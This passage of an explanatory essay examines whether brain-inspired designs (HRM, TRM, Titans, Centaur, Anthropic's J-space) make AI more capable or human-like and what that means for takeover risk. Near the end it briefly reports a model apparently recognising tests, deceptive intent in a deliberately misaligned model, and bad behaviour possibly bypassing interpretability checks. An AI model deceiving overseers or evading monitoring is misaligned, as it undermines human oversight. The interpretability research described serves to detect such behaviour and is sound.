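ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, independently tested HRM on puzzles its developers had never seen and published the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1, which ARC Prize considered impressive for such a small model, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, which it considered too low to count as meaningful progress. The drop from about 40% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles to 32% on the hidden ones wasn't a sign of cheating, because the two sets differ in difficulty and a model that had merely memorised the public puzzles would probably have done far worse.

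The check also included ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system and leave the rest alone. A team led by Konstantin Schürholt, a researcher at the AI company Ndea, replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer that had the same number of weights, and kept the rest of the procedure. The transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM, even though nobody had tuned it for the task. With only one pass through the outer loop, the two did equally well. HRM used more computation than the transformer, which may explain part of the difference.

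The outer loop mattered much more. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Much of the benefit came from using the loop in training. A network trained with many passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when each got only one pass in the test.

ARC Prize also found limits to what HRM had learned. HRM's developers had trained it on the example grids from the puzzles they later tested it on, which the rules allow as long as the answers stay hidden. When ARC Prize removed the 560 other puzzles from the training data, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. HRM also relies on an identification code for each puzzle, so unlike a person, it can't attempt a new puzzle whose code was absent from its training.

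The ablation is more informative than the score because the claim that brain science brings takeover closer depends on what engineers would have built without the borrowed idea. Wang and colleagues compared HRM with an ordinary transformer of the same size, and HRM scored 40.3% to the transformer's 21.0%. But HRM added both the brain-inspired hierarchy and the adaptive refinement loop, so their comparison couldn't show how much each contributed. ARC Prize's experiment separated the two and found that the hierarchy added a few points at most.

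Wang and colleagues also give brain-based reasons for HRM's outer loop, but engineers already had the method. They cite the brain's feedback connections as a reason for refining an answer repeatedly, and they link the corrections after each pass to rhythms that control when the brain learns. The Universal Transformer, which Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues introduced in 2018, had already applied the same layers repeatedly and learned when to stop. Anyone who wanted a better puzzle solver could have used the loop without having read about the cortex.

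### A smaller model with no biology

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) rebuilt HRM without appealing to the brain. Its Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, is a single two-layer network with about 7 million weights. TRM stores a proposed answer and some scratch work. The network revises the scratch work several times, uses it to revise the answer, and repeats the process. On this view, HRM had been doing something similar, and its supposedly abstract high-level state was simply the current answer.

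TRM did better than HRM with about a quarter of the weights. It scored 44.6% against 40.3% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and 7.8% against 5.0% on ARC-AGI-2. On the difficult Sudokus, a version of TRM reached 87.4% against HRM's 55.0%.

Jolicoeur-Martineau also put parts of HRM back into the Sudoku version of TRM. Using separate networks for the answer and the scratch work lowered its accuracy from 87.4% to 82.4%. Restoring HRM's training shortcut, which is more biologically plausible than the usual method, lowered it from 87.4% to 56.5%. The usual method for a network that works in many steps is to trace the error back through all of them. Wang and colleagues traced it through only the last update of each module, partly to save computer memory and partly because a brain is unlikely to store a complete record of its activity and work backwards through it.

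Later work mostly supports the finding that repetition matters and hierarchy doesn't. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that a plain transformer with a loop slightly outperformed HRM on Sudoku, while one without a loop did much worse. They also inserted internal states from one puzzle into the network as it worked on another. In Sudoku, the developing solution was mainly in the high-level state, but in mazes, replacing the low-level state did most of the damage until the final step, which suggests that the low-level module held the route. HRM's two modules therefore don't split the work into slow planning and fast execution as clearly as its design implies.

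Neither model is a general reasoner. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports that HRM sometimes fails a Sudoku with a single empty cell. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) attributes 10.75 points of TRM's score to a vote among 1,000 answers to altered versions of each puzzle, and reports that accuracy drops to zero if the puzzle's code is missing. HRM can't produce text. *CosmicFish-HRM* (2026) describes an attempt to build HRM's hierarchy into a language model, but that model is compact, so the hierarchy's effect at frontier scale is still unclear.

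Brain science may still deserve some indirect credit. Jolicoeur-Martineau started from HRM, whose designers drew on the cortex, so a doubtful theory about the brain helped to produce a good small puzzle solver. An idea can be useful even if it doesn't survive in the final design. But this is a weaker claim than saying that findings about the brain make AI more capable, and almost any source of new ideas could help in the same way.

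### Maps, concepts and spikes

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural sampling from cognitive maps enables goal-directed imagination and planning*, took their inspiration from the hippocampus. Their system, from a collaboration between Graz University of Technology, Tsinghua University and Italy's National Research Council, learns a map in which related situations lie near one another, whether or not the situations are places. It then imagines possible routes to a goal. At each imagined step it scores the available actions with a simple rule:

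u = W(s* − ŝ)

Here s* is the goal, ŝ is the imagined situation, and W is a learned table that converts the difference between them into a score for each action. An action scores highly if it leads toward the goal. The system also learns which actions are possible in each situation and adds some randomness so that it explores several routes before choosing one.

The researchers tested the planner on navigating a two-dimensional space, navigating an abstract space with more dimensions, and assembling silhouettes out of blocks. Graz University of Technology (2026) reports success on all three and claims that the system adapts to changed situations without retraining. It also claims a large energy saving over language models, but its announcement doesn't include a measurement of the saving or a rival planner's score. Even a measured saving would mean little, because assembling silhouettes and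 writing software are such different tasks. The researchers describe the work as fairly early-stage and don't intend the planner to compete with language models. They see a use for it in robots and other devices with limited power.

CATS Net, which researchers in China described in *Nature Computational Science* in 2026, is a model of how people form concepts. One part compresses a category, such as a kind of animal, into a short list of numbers. That list controls a second part, which judges whether a picture fits the category. One network can pass its list to another, somewhat as people share a concept by naming it. The researchers found similarities between the arrangement of these concepts and scans of people's brains. This is evidence of a human-like mechanism, which could be valuable to psychologists, but it isn't much evidence of greater capability, because ordinary networks already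 judge pictures well and the researchers worked far below frontier scale.

Other researchers copy how neurons communicate. A neuron sends brief pulses, called spikes, and is silent most of the time. Neuromorphic chips, such as Intel's Loihi 2, imitate this by computing only when a spike arrives, which can save a lot of energy. In September 2025 Yuqi Pan and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented SpikingBrain, a family of language models with spiking units. The smaller model has 7 billion weights and kept most of the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary transformer from Alibaba. It began replying to a 4-million-token input over 100 times sooner than Qwen2.5-7B did.

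Pan and colleagues built SpikingBrain by converting Qwen's weights and training the result further, so most of its ability came from a model with no spikes. Its speed came mainly from forms of attention that need less computation, which any engineer can use without imitating neurons. Spikes should save energy on neuromorphic hardware, but the team trained its models on conventional graphics processors. The larger model has 76 billion weights, which is big for a spiking network but well short of frontier models.

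### Memory that changes after training

Research at Google comes closest to bringing brain-inspired learning into the mainstream. In *Titans*, published at the end of 2024, Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni described a language model with a memory that keeps learning while the model reads. They began from the observation that people remember surprising events better than expected ones. The memory is itself a small neural network, and its weights, M, change with each new piece of text:

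M<sub>new</sub> = (1 − α)M<sub>old</sub> + S<sub>new</sub>

S<sub>new</sub> = ηS<sub>old</sub> − θ∇ℓ

The gradient of the error, ∇ℓ, measures how the weights would have to change to remember the new text better, and is large when the text is surprising. θ sets how strongly a surprise changes the memory, η makes the effect of a recent surprise last longer, and α makes old memories fade.

A memory with one weight can show the effect. Suppose the right value is 1, the error is the squared difference, θ is 0.1, and α and η are 0. If the memory holds 0.2, the text is surprising and the weight rises by 0.16, but if it holds 0.9, the weight rises by only 0.02.

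Titans models, the largest of which had 760 million weights, processed inputs of over 2 million tokens and beat transformers of the same size by a few points on standard language tests. As Behrouz and colleagues acknowledge, the equations are gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, with two common additions called momentum and weight decay. The new idea was to keep this process running after training, for a reason drawn from psychology.

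Behrouz and colleagues extended the idea in *Nested Learning* (2025). They compare current language models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones. They propose a model whose parts update at different rates, which they relate to the brain's rhythms. With 1.3 billion weights, their model, Hope, averaged about 57% on a set of language and reasoning tests, against about 52% for a transformer of the same size. Titans had already reached almost 57%, so the extra timescales added little on these tests, although Hope did well on tests of long inputs and continual learning.

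These results are more promising than HRM's for improving general AI with ideas from the brain, because they concern language models, the comparisons are between models of equal size, and the methods address a real weakness. But a gain in a model with 1.3 billion weights may shrink or disappear in a much larger one, such as DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion. Convolution similarly lost much of its advantage over vision transformers when the transformers had enough data. Google doesn't appear to have announced using either method in any of its flagship Gemini models.

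### Comparison with frontier models

General language models have overtaken the small puzzle solvers on the ARC-AGI benchmarks. In December 2025, ARC Prize listed a verified score of 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 for Claude Opus 4.5. The 2026 scores are far higher. The table compares ARC Prize's results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with the results it got when it checked HRM and replicated TRM.

| System | Weights | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle |
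|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 32% | 2% | $1.48 |
| TRM | 7 million | 40% | 6.2% | $1.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Undisclosed | 98% | 77% | $0.52 |

The costs aren't strictly comparable, because HRM's includes training the model from scratch, while Gemini's is the price of using a model that Google has already trained at great expense. Still, anyone who wants the puzzles solved can now get better answers for less money from a general model. TRM remains remarkable for its size and won first place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards, but it doesn't rival general models. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) describes a version that met the computing limits of the ARC Prize contest and scored 6.67% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

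A newer benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, is a better test of the complaint about brittle learning. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules by acting. People can solve all of them. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software for connecting a model to the games. It scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. Zador and colleagues call this sort of input management a workaround, but it was evidently enough for these games. The games don't involve physical interaction, so the result doesn't narrow the gap there.

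No frontier developer appears to have publicly attributed a large gain in a flagship model to a finding about the brain. When OpenAI introduced its o1 reasoning model in 2024, it attributed the model's performance to reinforcement learning and extra computing time spent on each problem. It compared this to a person thinking for a long time before answering a hard question, but the comparison was an illustration and didn't rest on a psychological finding. DeepSeek gave a similar explanation for R1, which learned to reason by being rewarded for correct answers.

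Companies now keep many details of their best models secret, so one of those models could use a mechanism borrowed from the brain without outsiders knowing. Google is a plausible place to look, given its research on memory and Demis Hassabis's background in neuroscience. But secrecy gives us little reason to believe the effect is large. Where researchers have published enough for others to examine the parts of a brain-inspired system, as with HRM, the part copied from the brain has contributed much less than the headline score suggested.

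## Whether AI becomes more like the human mind as it improves

Copying the brain has added little to AI's capability so far, at least where researchers have measured the effect. But AI could become more like the human mind without anyone deliberately copying the brain. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and machines that recognise faces or plan journeys face some of the problems that brains evolved to solve. For several years, neuroscientists had good evidence that better networks were also more brain-like. If that trend had continued, capability and human-likeness would at least go together, which people who expect brain science to bring takeover closer often assume.

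To measure how humanlike a network is, researchers commonly check whether its internal activity predicts brain recordings, whether its outputs predict people's choices, and whether its mistakes match people's. A network can do well on any of these tests without having anything like a human mind, and none of them measures motives.

### Brain recordings, choices and mistakes

To compare a network with a brain, researchers show both the same pictures or sentences. They record the brain's response to each one, with electrodes or a scanner, and save the activity of the network's units. Then they use linear regression to predict the recordings from a weighted sum of the units' activity. They fit the weights on some of the pictures or sentences and test them on the rest.

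Recordings are noisy because a neuron's response to the same picture varies each time. Researchers therefore show each picture several times and estimate how much of the response is consistent. Suppose 60% of the variation in a neuron's responses depends on the picture and the rest is noise. A network that predicts 30% of the variation scores 50%, because that is half of what any model could predict.

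A high score shows that the network contains the right information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. It doesn't show that the network uses this information or computed it the way the brain did. The information may also be trivial. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues re-examined some widely used recordings of people reading. They found that sentence length and position in the passage explained why an untrained language model could predict some of the brain activity.

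To compare a model with people's choices, researchers give it an experiment's instructions and everything a participant has done so far, and the model assigns a probability to each option the participant could choose next. The penalty is calculated as in pre-training, so a model that gives each of two options a 50% probability gets 0.69, and a useful model must score lower. Even a very low penalty only shows that the model can predict the next choice of someone whose earlier choices it has seen. It might behave nothing like a person if it had to make all the choices itself.

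Two systems can also be equally accurate but fail on different items. Error consistency measures whether they fail on the same items more often than their accuracies would lead one to expect. Robert Geirhos and colleagues applied it to vision in 2020, using a formula that Jacob Cohen, a psychologist, had published in 1960:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

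A person and a network agree on an item when both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose the person correctly names 90 pictures out of 100 and the network names 80. If their mistakes are unrelated, both should be right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the pictures and wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, so the expected agreement is 74%. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23, and they both fail on five pictures rather than the two expected by chance.

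A κ of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. With these accuracies, κ can't go above about 0.62, because the network makes ten more mistakes than the person, so at least ten of its mistakes can't overlap with the person's. κ also doesn't depend on what the wrong answers were. If a person takes a blurry cat for a dog and a network takes it for a teapot, they count as agreeing, even though the blur may be the only reason both failed. Geirhos and colleagues found that the mistakes of convolutional networks overlapped with people's only a little more than expected by chance.

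### Centaur's training and results

Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced Centaur, a language model built to predict people's choices, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, containing 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants. The experiments covered memory, learning, planning and decisions such as which of several slot machines to play. They started from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, kept its weights fixed, and added new weights amounting to 0.15% of the original number. Training the new weights to predict the participants' choices took about five days on one graphics processor.

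Centaur was trained on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment, then tested on the other participants and on experiments that differed from the training data to varying degrees. The table gives the average penalties, so lower is better. Penalties in different rows aren't comparable, because the experiments offer different choices.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised psychological model |
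|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the training experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A slot-machine task with three machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, which was absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

A penalty of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave about 64% probability to the participant's choice. Llama gave it about 56%, and the specialised models about 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues could compare them. But Llama, without any special training on experiments, predicted choices almost as well as models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks.

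Predicting one choice at a time is a limited test, so Binz and colleagues also had Centaur complete some experiments on its own. In a slot-machine task, it averaged 54.12 points, compared with 52.78 for people, and explored unfamiliar options about as much as they did. In another study, participants predicted moves in economic games. Like the original participants, Centaur did much better at predicting people (64% correct) than at predicting an artificial agent (35%).

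Training on choices also made Centaur's internal activity a better predictor of brain activity. Binz and colleagues found that it consistently predicted brain scans of 94 people doing a decision task better than Llama's did. The evidence from a reading task was much weaker, because it came from only five people and the improvement was statistically significant only when the researchers combined all the network's layers.

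Centaur therefore acquired some human-like behaviour, and perhaps a little human-like internal structure, without its designers building in a theory of how people think. Psychologists did contribute by devising the experiments and collecting the data, but this gave the model examples of human behaviour, which language models also get from ordinary text. A model can become more human-like by training on human data even when brain science offers no guidance on how to build it.

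### The case against Centaur

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, argue that Centaur's good predictions hide serious failures in how it behaves. They illustrate this with a task in which one of two slot machines pays out more often, until the odds suddenly reverse. A crude model that always predicts the player will repeat the last choice is right most of the time, because players usually do. But if that model plays the game itself, it may stay with the wrong machine indefinitely.

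They ran a version of this task in which one machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds reversed after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did, but when the models played for themselves, Llama adapted to the reversal more convincingly. In some runs Centaur kept choosing the same machine to the end. The choices used for comparison came from a simulated learner that followed Rescorla and Wagner's equation, so the test is weaker evidence about people than it appears to be.

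The second task Namazova and colleagues used had human data. Players chose freely between two machines either once or six times. People explore more when they have six choices, because they can use what they learn in later ones. Centaur didn't reproduce this effect, even though the task was in its training data and Binz and colleagues had reported a close match on it. Both results could be correct, because Binz and colleagues compared overall scores and an estimate of how much each player explored, while Namazova and colleagues tracked how often players chose the better machine as the game went on.

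Namazova and colleagues also gave Centaur the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which wasn't in its training data. The player has to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, then notice when the rule changes. Centaur made far more errors than people, both by continuing to use old rules and by abandoning correct ones.

Centaur may be relying heavily on patterns in a participant's earlier choices. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Liu and Ding, who removed the instructions from experiments or replaced them with misleading ones. Centaur often still fit people's original choices. If it had been using the instructions as people do, different instructions should have produced different predictions. The paper also cites a study in which small wording changes altered what a task meant to people and broke the match with human responses.

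Other critics argue that predicting people's choices doesn't show that a model thinks as they do. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a model of behaviour without cognition and points out that the same method would probably work on any data with regular patterns. If Binz and colleagues had used the choices of ten thousand pigeons, they might have produced an excellent predictor of pigeons, but this wouldn't show that Llama thought like a pigeon. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects, much as Block did in 1981, that matching outputs isn't enough.

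Binz and colleagues show how Centaur could help psychologists find a theory of the mind, though they don't claim it is one already. A language model suggested that people choosing between two products with expert ratings pick the one with more positive ratings and use the best expert to break a tie. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but this rule didn't, and found people who sided with a better expert against the majority. They changed the rule to a weighted mixture of counting ratings and trusting the best expert. The new rule fitted the data about as well as Centaur, and a person can understand it.

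Two of Centaur's creators later tested it against a stricter standard. In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) compared how Centaur and frontier models went about tasks, as well as the answers they gave. According to Richardson and colleagues' summary, Centaur was more human-like than the frontier models but still distinguishable from people. Training a model directly on the human process helped on the tasks used in training but made little difference on new ones.

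*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) finds Centaur's simulations useful for a new experiment, but attributes this partly to favourable conditions. The task was close to Centaur's training data, and each choice was independent of earlier ones, so the failures with sequences that Namazova and colleagues reported couldn't arise. The paper recommends using real participants when an experiment is further from the training data.

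The critics have shown that Centaur is a poor stand-in for a human mind. That matters a great deal to psychologists but less for takeover risk, because a machine can predict people without thinking the way they do. The concern is limited, however, because Centaur predicts well mainly when it can see someone's earlier choices in a simple, familiar task. Tests of theory of mind and persuasion are better evidence of whether AI can handle people in less orderly situations.

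### Better vision, worse fit to the brain

About a year after a large convolutional network won the 2012 image-recognition contest, Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that networks trained only to recognise objects could predict the responses of neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a region that helps them recognise objects. Networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted the neurons better. Neuroscientists found this very encouraging, because it seemed that engineers trying to build better products might also explain vision without intending to.

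Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that this relationship has since reversed. They looked at Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour. The fit to monkey neurons improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. At that point, the best networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. The fit then declined as accuracy continued to rise.

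Brain-Score lets people submit models without saying how they trained them, so Linsley and colleagues repeated the analysis on hundreds of networks from a public library, with a different set of monkey recordings. On a version of ImageNet that five people spent a year labelling for comparison, 111 of the networks matched human accuracy and four exceeded it. As accuracy increased, the networks' fit to the neurons again rose and then fell. EVA-02, a 2023 network with superhuman accuracy, fitted the neurons no better than MobileNetV3, from 2019.

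The likely reason is that the better networks use different parts of the picture than people do. Linsley and colleagues asked people to mark the parts of photographs that mattered for recognising the object, then compared these marks with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The most human-like network captured about half of the variation in people's marks, and more accurate networks did considerably worse. Some relied on background texture or even watermarks. A network that recognises boats partly by the water around them may be more accurate on internet photographs, but it doesn't recognise boats the way people do.

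Among the less accurate networks, those trained on more data fitted the neurons better. Among the more accurate ones, neither the amount of data, the number of weights nor the type of network explained the differences in fit. This suggests that making networks bigger won't restore the likeness. Linsley and colleagues restored some of it by training networks to rely on the regions that people had marked. These networks fitted the monkey neurons better and reacted more like people to images designed to fool them. However, engineers who only want accuracy have little reason to train networks this way.

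Research on macaques supports this view. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (2026) announced that Benjamin Cowley and colleagues had trained networks directly on the responses of neurons in the monkeys' visual cortex. The networks predicted these responses over 30% better than competing models. The researchers then compressed them to about a thousandth of their size, small enough to attach to an email. A very good model of part of the visual system can apparently be tiny, the opposite of what one would expect if scale made models brain-like.

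All of this evidence concerns vision, mostly recognizing objects in still photographs, but there is some sign of the same pattern in language. In 2023 Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler compared language models of different sizes with records of how long people spent reading each word. Larger models predicted the next word better, but the probabilities they gave to words were a worse guide to where readers slowed down. In 2025 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues found that a language model's fit to the brain's language regions improved early in training, while the model was learning grammar, and then levelled off while its other abilities kept improving. The pattern may not hold for today's best models, which are far larger than those either group used.

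These results show that engineers can make AI more capable while it becomes less like a person, so the assumed link between capability and human-likeness doesn't hold. People who fear takeover therefore can't take comfort in a lack of human-likeness as a sign that AI is still weak. People overseeing a capable but less human-like system would also have less reason to trust their intuitions about when it will fail.

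### A workspace that nobody designed

The strongest evidence that AI can become more human-like on its own comes from inside a language model. In 1988 Bernard Baars proposed that the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel and outside awareness, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace where all of them can use it. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed this into a theory about neurons. The theory predicts that people can report what is in the workspace but not most of what goes on outside it.

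Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began by searching for internal activity that makes the model disposed to say a particular word. If h is the model's internal state partway through its layers, and h<sub>final</sub> is the state from which it picks a word, they computed

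J = average of ∂h<sub>final</sub> / ∂h

The researchers measured how much a small nudge to the earlier state would change the later one, then averaged the results over a thousand texts. If each state were a single number, and a nudge of 0.01 changed the final number by 0.02 in one text and 0.04 in another, J, the average ratio, would be 3. Averaging removes connections that exist only in one context. The result lets researchers translate the model's internal state into a list of words it is ready to use, whether or not it does.

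In one experiment, the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The copied text contained no sign of the calculation, but "nine" and then "seven" appeared among the internal words as information passed through the layers. In another, the model had to think of a sport and name it. It was going to say soccer, but when the researchers replaced the internal pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, it said rugby.

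The researchers named this set of patterns the J-space. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activity but has a disproportionate effect on its answers. The researchers split the model's internal pattern for a concept into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part for that of another concept put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the outside part.

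A test with a Spanish passage shows the division of labour. The researchers replaced the model's internal pattern for Spanish with the one for French. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and it gave the franc as the country's old currency. But when it simply continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. According to Anthropic, with the J-space blocked entirely, the model could still write fluently and recall simple facts, but it lost its more complex reasoning.

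Claude developed a workspace during pre-training without anyone designing it, before post-training taught the model to act as an assistant. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, think the workspace emerged because it's useful for flexible planning, and they call the finding a landmark. Their judgement matters because they know global workspace theory better than almost anyone, though they also have an interest in seeing it confirmed. Anthropic invited their response and included it in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

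Dehaene and Naccache also list important differences. In people, information enters the workspace all at once, which they call ignition, and the workspace can handle very little at a time. Early drafts of the research didn't establish either of these for Claude. Gurnee and colleagues then added analyses in which the J-space settled abruptly on one reading of ambiguous evidence. They also found that about 25 words can be active at once, but that these amount to roughly six distinct ideas. Holding a concept in mind made the model only moderately worse at arithmetic. Dehaene and Naccache still think it is unclear whether the model's limits are like people's.

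Other differences come from the design of transformers. A brain can sustain a thought by passing signals around in loops, while a transformer passes them through its layers in one direction and has to write text to think for longer. A transformer can also access its internal states from earlier in the text without loss, which human memory can't do. Claude has no body and no lasting memory of past events. The method finds only concepts that correspond to single words or parts of words, so it may miss much of the structure.

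Anthropic studied its own models, so independent checks matter. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the method on an openly available model, which is a start. *J-Space* also stresses that the result doesn't show whether Claude has experiences, a question on which Gurnee and colleagues take no position.

The finding doesn't explain why the likeness exists. Any system that has to reason flexibly may tend to develop a shared workspace, because its parts need access to the same intermediate results. Or the model may have picked up the structure from human writing, which was produced by minds that have such a workspace. Studying a network trained to reason without any human text could help separate these explanations, but the existing experiments can't. Either way, engineers didn't need neuroscience to produce the workspace.

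Neuroscience did help researchers find it, however. The same method revealed words such as "fake" and "fictional" when Claude was apparently treating a situation as a test, and signs of deceptive intent in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. A theory of the brain thus made AI easier to inspect, which should make takeover harder. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised bad behaviour might bypass the J-space, as other automatic behaviour does.

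### Studies that assume likeness

Many papers about human-like AI assume the conclusion they are supposed to test. Adrian de Wynter, a researcher at Microsoft and the University of York, examined 315 papers on language models from mid-2024 to mid-2026. The Decoder's *Microsoft researcher builds a working neural network out of goats* reports that 57% of them assumed the models had human-like traits, and 36% reached matching conclusions. Of the 47 papers that set out to study such traits, 77% concluded that the models had them.

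Suppose a researcher assumes that a chatbot can feel fear, then asks it to rate its fear before and after a threatening message. Only someone who already believes that the ratings reflect a feeling would see a higher rating afterwards as evidence of fear. If the rating doesn't change, the researcher can blame the questionnaire. De Wynter recommends describing what a model does under particular conditions without attributing human traits to it.

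De Wynter built a tiny working neural network in the game *Age of Empires II*, using goats as its signals. He argues that one could in principle run a whole language model this way, or by having the residents of Boston text each other the steps of the calculation, and that few people would then say Boston felt afraid. The thought experiment helps people avoid being swayed by a chat interface. But the residents could in principle also text each other the steps of a simulated human brain. Whether a language model's computation resembles a brain's depends on the steps themselves, not on who carries them out, so the thought experiment can't settle that question.

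His figures also need some caution, because he used GPT-5.2 to filter the papers and because a paper's wording can contain an assumption that the paper doesn't depend on. But the habit is clearly widespread. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of articles and found that human terms for language models were common and increasingly so. They think this habit can also hold back engineering, for instance when researchers assume that a model has to reason in ordinary language because people do.

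De Wynter's objection is strongest against studies that rely on a model's self-reports. It is weaker against Linsley and colleagues, who used a test that networks could fail and found that the best networks increasingly failed it. Its strength against Gurnee and colleagues is somewhere in between. They describe the model's internal activity as thoughts, which assumes a lot, but they selected the J-space only for its connection to words and then checked whether it had the other properties of a workspace. The Spanish passage could easily have turned into French along with the answers, which would have counted against them.

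## Whether AI's builders must understand the brain first

Anthropic's engineers didn't plan a global workspace for Claude, but researchers found that training had produced something like one. That finding counts against a 2011 argument by Paul Allen, a Microsoft co-founder who also founded a brain research institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves. *The Singularity Isn’t Near* held that nobody could create the software for superhuman machines without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Allen and Greaves were answering Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had predicted that machines would surpass all human abilities by 2045, an event he calls the singularity.

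### The complexity brake

Faster computers wouldn't be enough, in Allen and Greaves's view, because a human-level machine also needs the right software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), a reconstruction of the argument by a research group that studies AI forecasts, gives three ways to get it:

1. Scientists work out in detail how the brain produces thought, and engineers write software that does the same.
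2. Engineers duplicate a brain.
3. Engineers build something equivalent to a brain from scratch.

Allen and Greaves expected all of these to be slow, largely because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and more complicated theories to explain it. According to a passage in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), the closer they look at the brain, the more variation they find among neurons.

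The brake would matter even if research kept accelerating. Suppose every answered question about the brain raises two more, each as hard as the first. After ten rounds, one question has become 1,024. Scientists who doubled their output each round could answer every question in that round and still never finish. Kurzweil's exponential growth would be real but would bring nobody closer to a complete theory. However, an engineer might not need a complete theory, and the example doesn't show how many of the 1,024 answers would be useful for building a machine.

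Allen and Greaves also thought that neuroscience advances too irregularly to follow a schedule. One example in AI Impacts' reconstruction of their argument is the discovery of long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of the connections between neurons. They believed that AI research was similarly unpredictable and that the complexity brake slowed it too.

AI Impacts judged the argument too thin to evaluate, but didn't reject it. Its conclusion depends on how fast brain science and AI are progressing and how far they have to go, and people with at least as much expertise as Allen disagreed with him about both. Settling the matter would require measuring progress in the two fields. AI researchers have since produced several such measures, but neuroscientists still have no agreed way to say how much of the brain they understand.

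### Kurzweil's argument from the genome

*Kurzweil responds* (2011) complained that Allen had cited only a 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in Kurzweil's 2005 book. One of those arguments is that the size of the human genome limits how complicated the brain's design can be. The genome contains about 800 million bytes of information, but much of it is repetitive, and Kurzweil estimated that it compresses to about 50 million bytes (quoted in Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*, 2010). A large computer program can be bigger than that.

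The genome can't list the brain's connections one by one. An adult brain has around 86 billion neurons and perhaps 100 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Identifying one neuron takes about 36 bits, or 4.5 bytes, so listing only each synapse's target would take about 450 trillion bytes, roughly nine million times Kurzweil's figure. He concludes that the brain must consist largely of repeated modules. In the cerebellum, for example, he counts about ten billion repeats of a module made of four types of neuron.

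The biologist PZ Myers attacked this argument a year before Allen and Greaves's article. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, accepted that the cortex repeats similar elements, but objected that each neuron differs from its neighbours in important ways that the genome doesn't specify. As an embryo grows, its cells interact and add information to what the genome supplied. You therefore can't put a limit on the brain's complexity by measuring the genome, just as you can't tell how complicated a computer's operating system is by counting the transistors in its Intel processor.

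Myers is right about the finished brain, but some of the added information comes from experience, and AI gets its equivalent from training data. The instructions for training a language model can be short even though the resulting weights fill hundreds of gigabytes. Kurzweil's argument therefore gives some reason to think that a compact starting design and a lot of learning can produce intelligence. It gives no reason to think that the design is easy to find, because a short program can be extremely obscure, and it doesn't show that scientists will soon understand the brain. Myers pointed out that Kurzweil had no measure of how much scientists already understood, and AI Impacts made a similar complaint about Allen.

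### Understanding a chip and a worm

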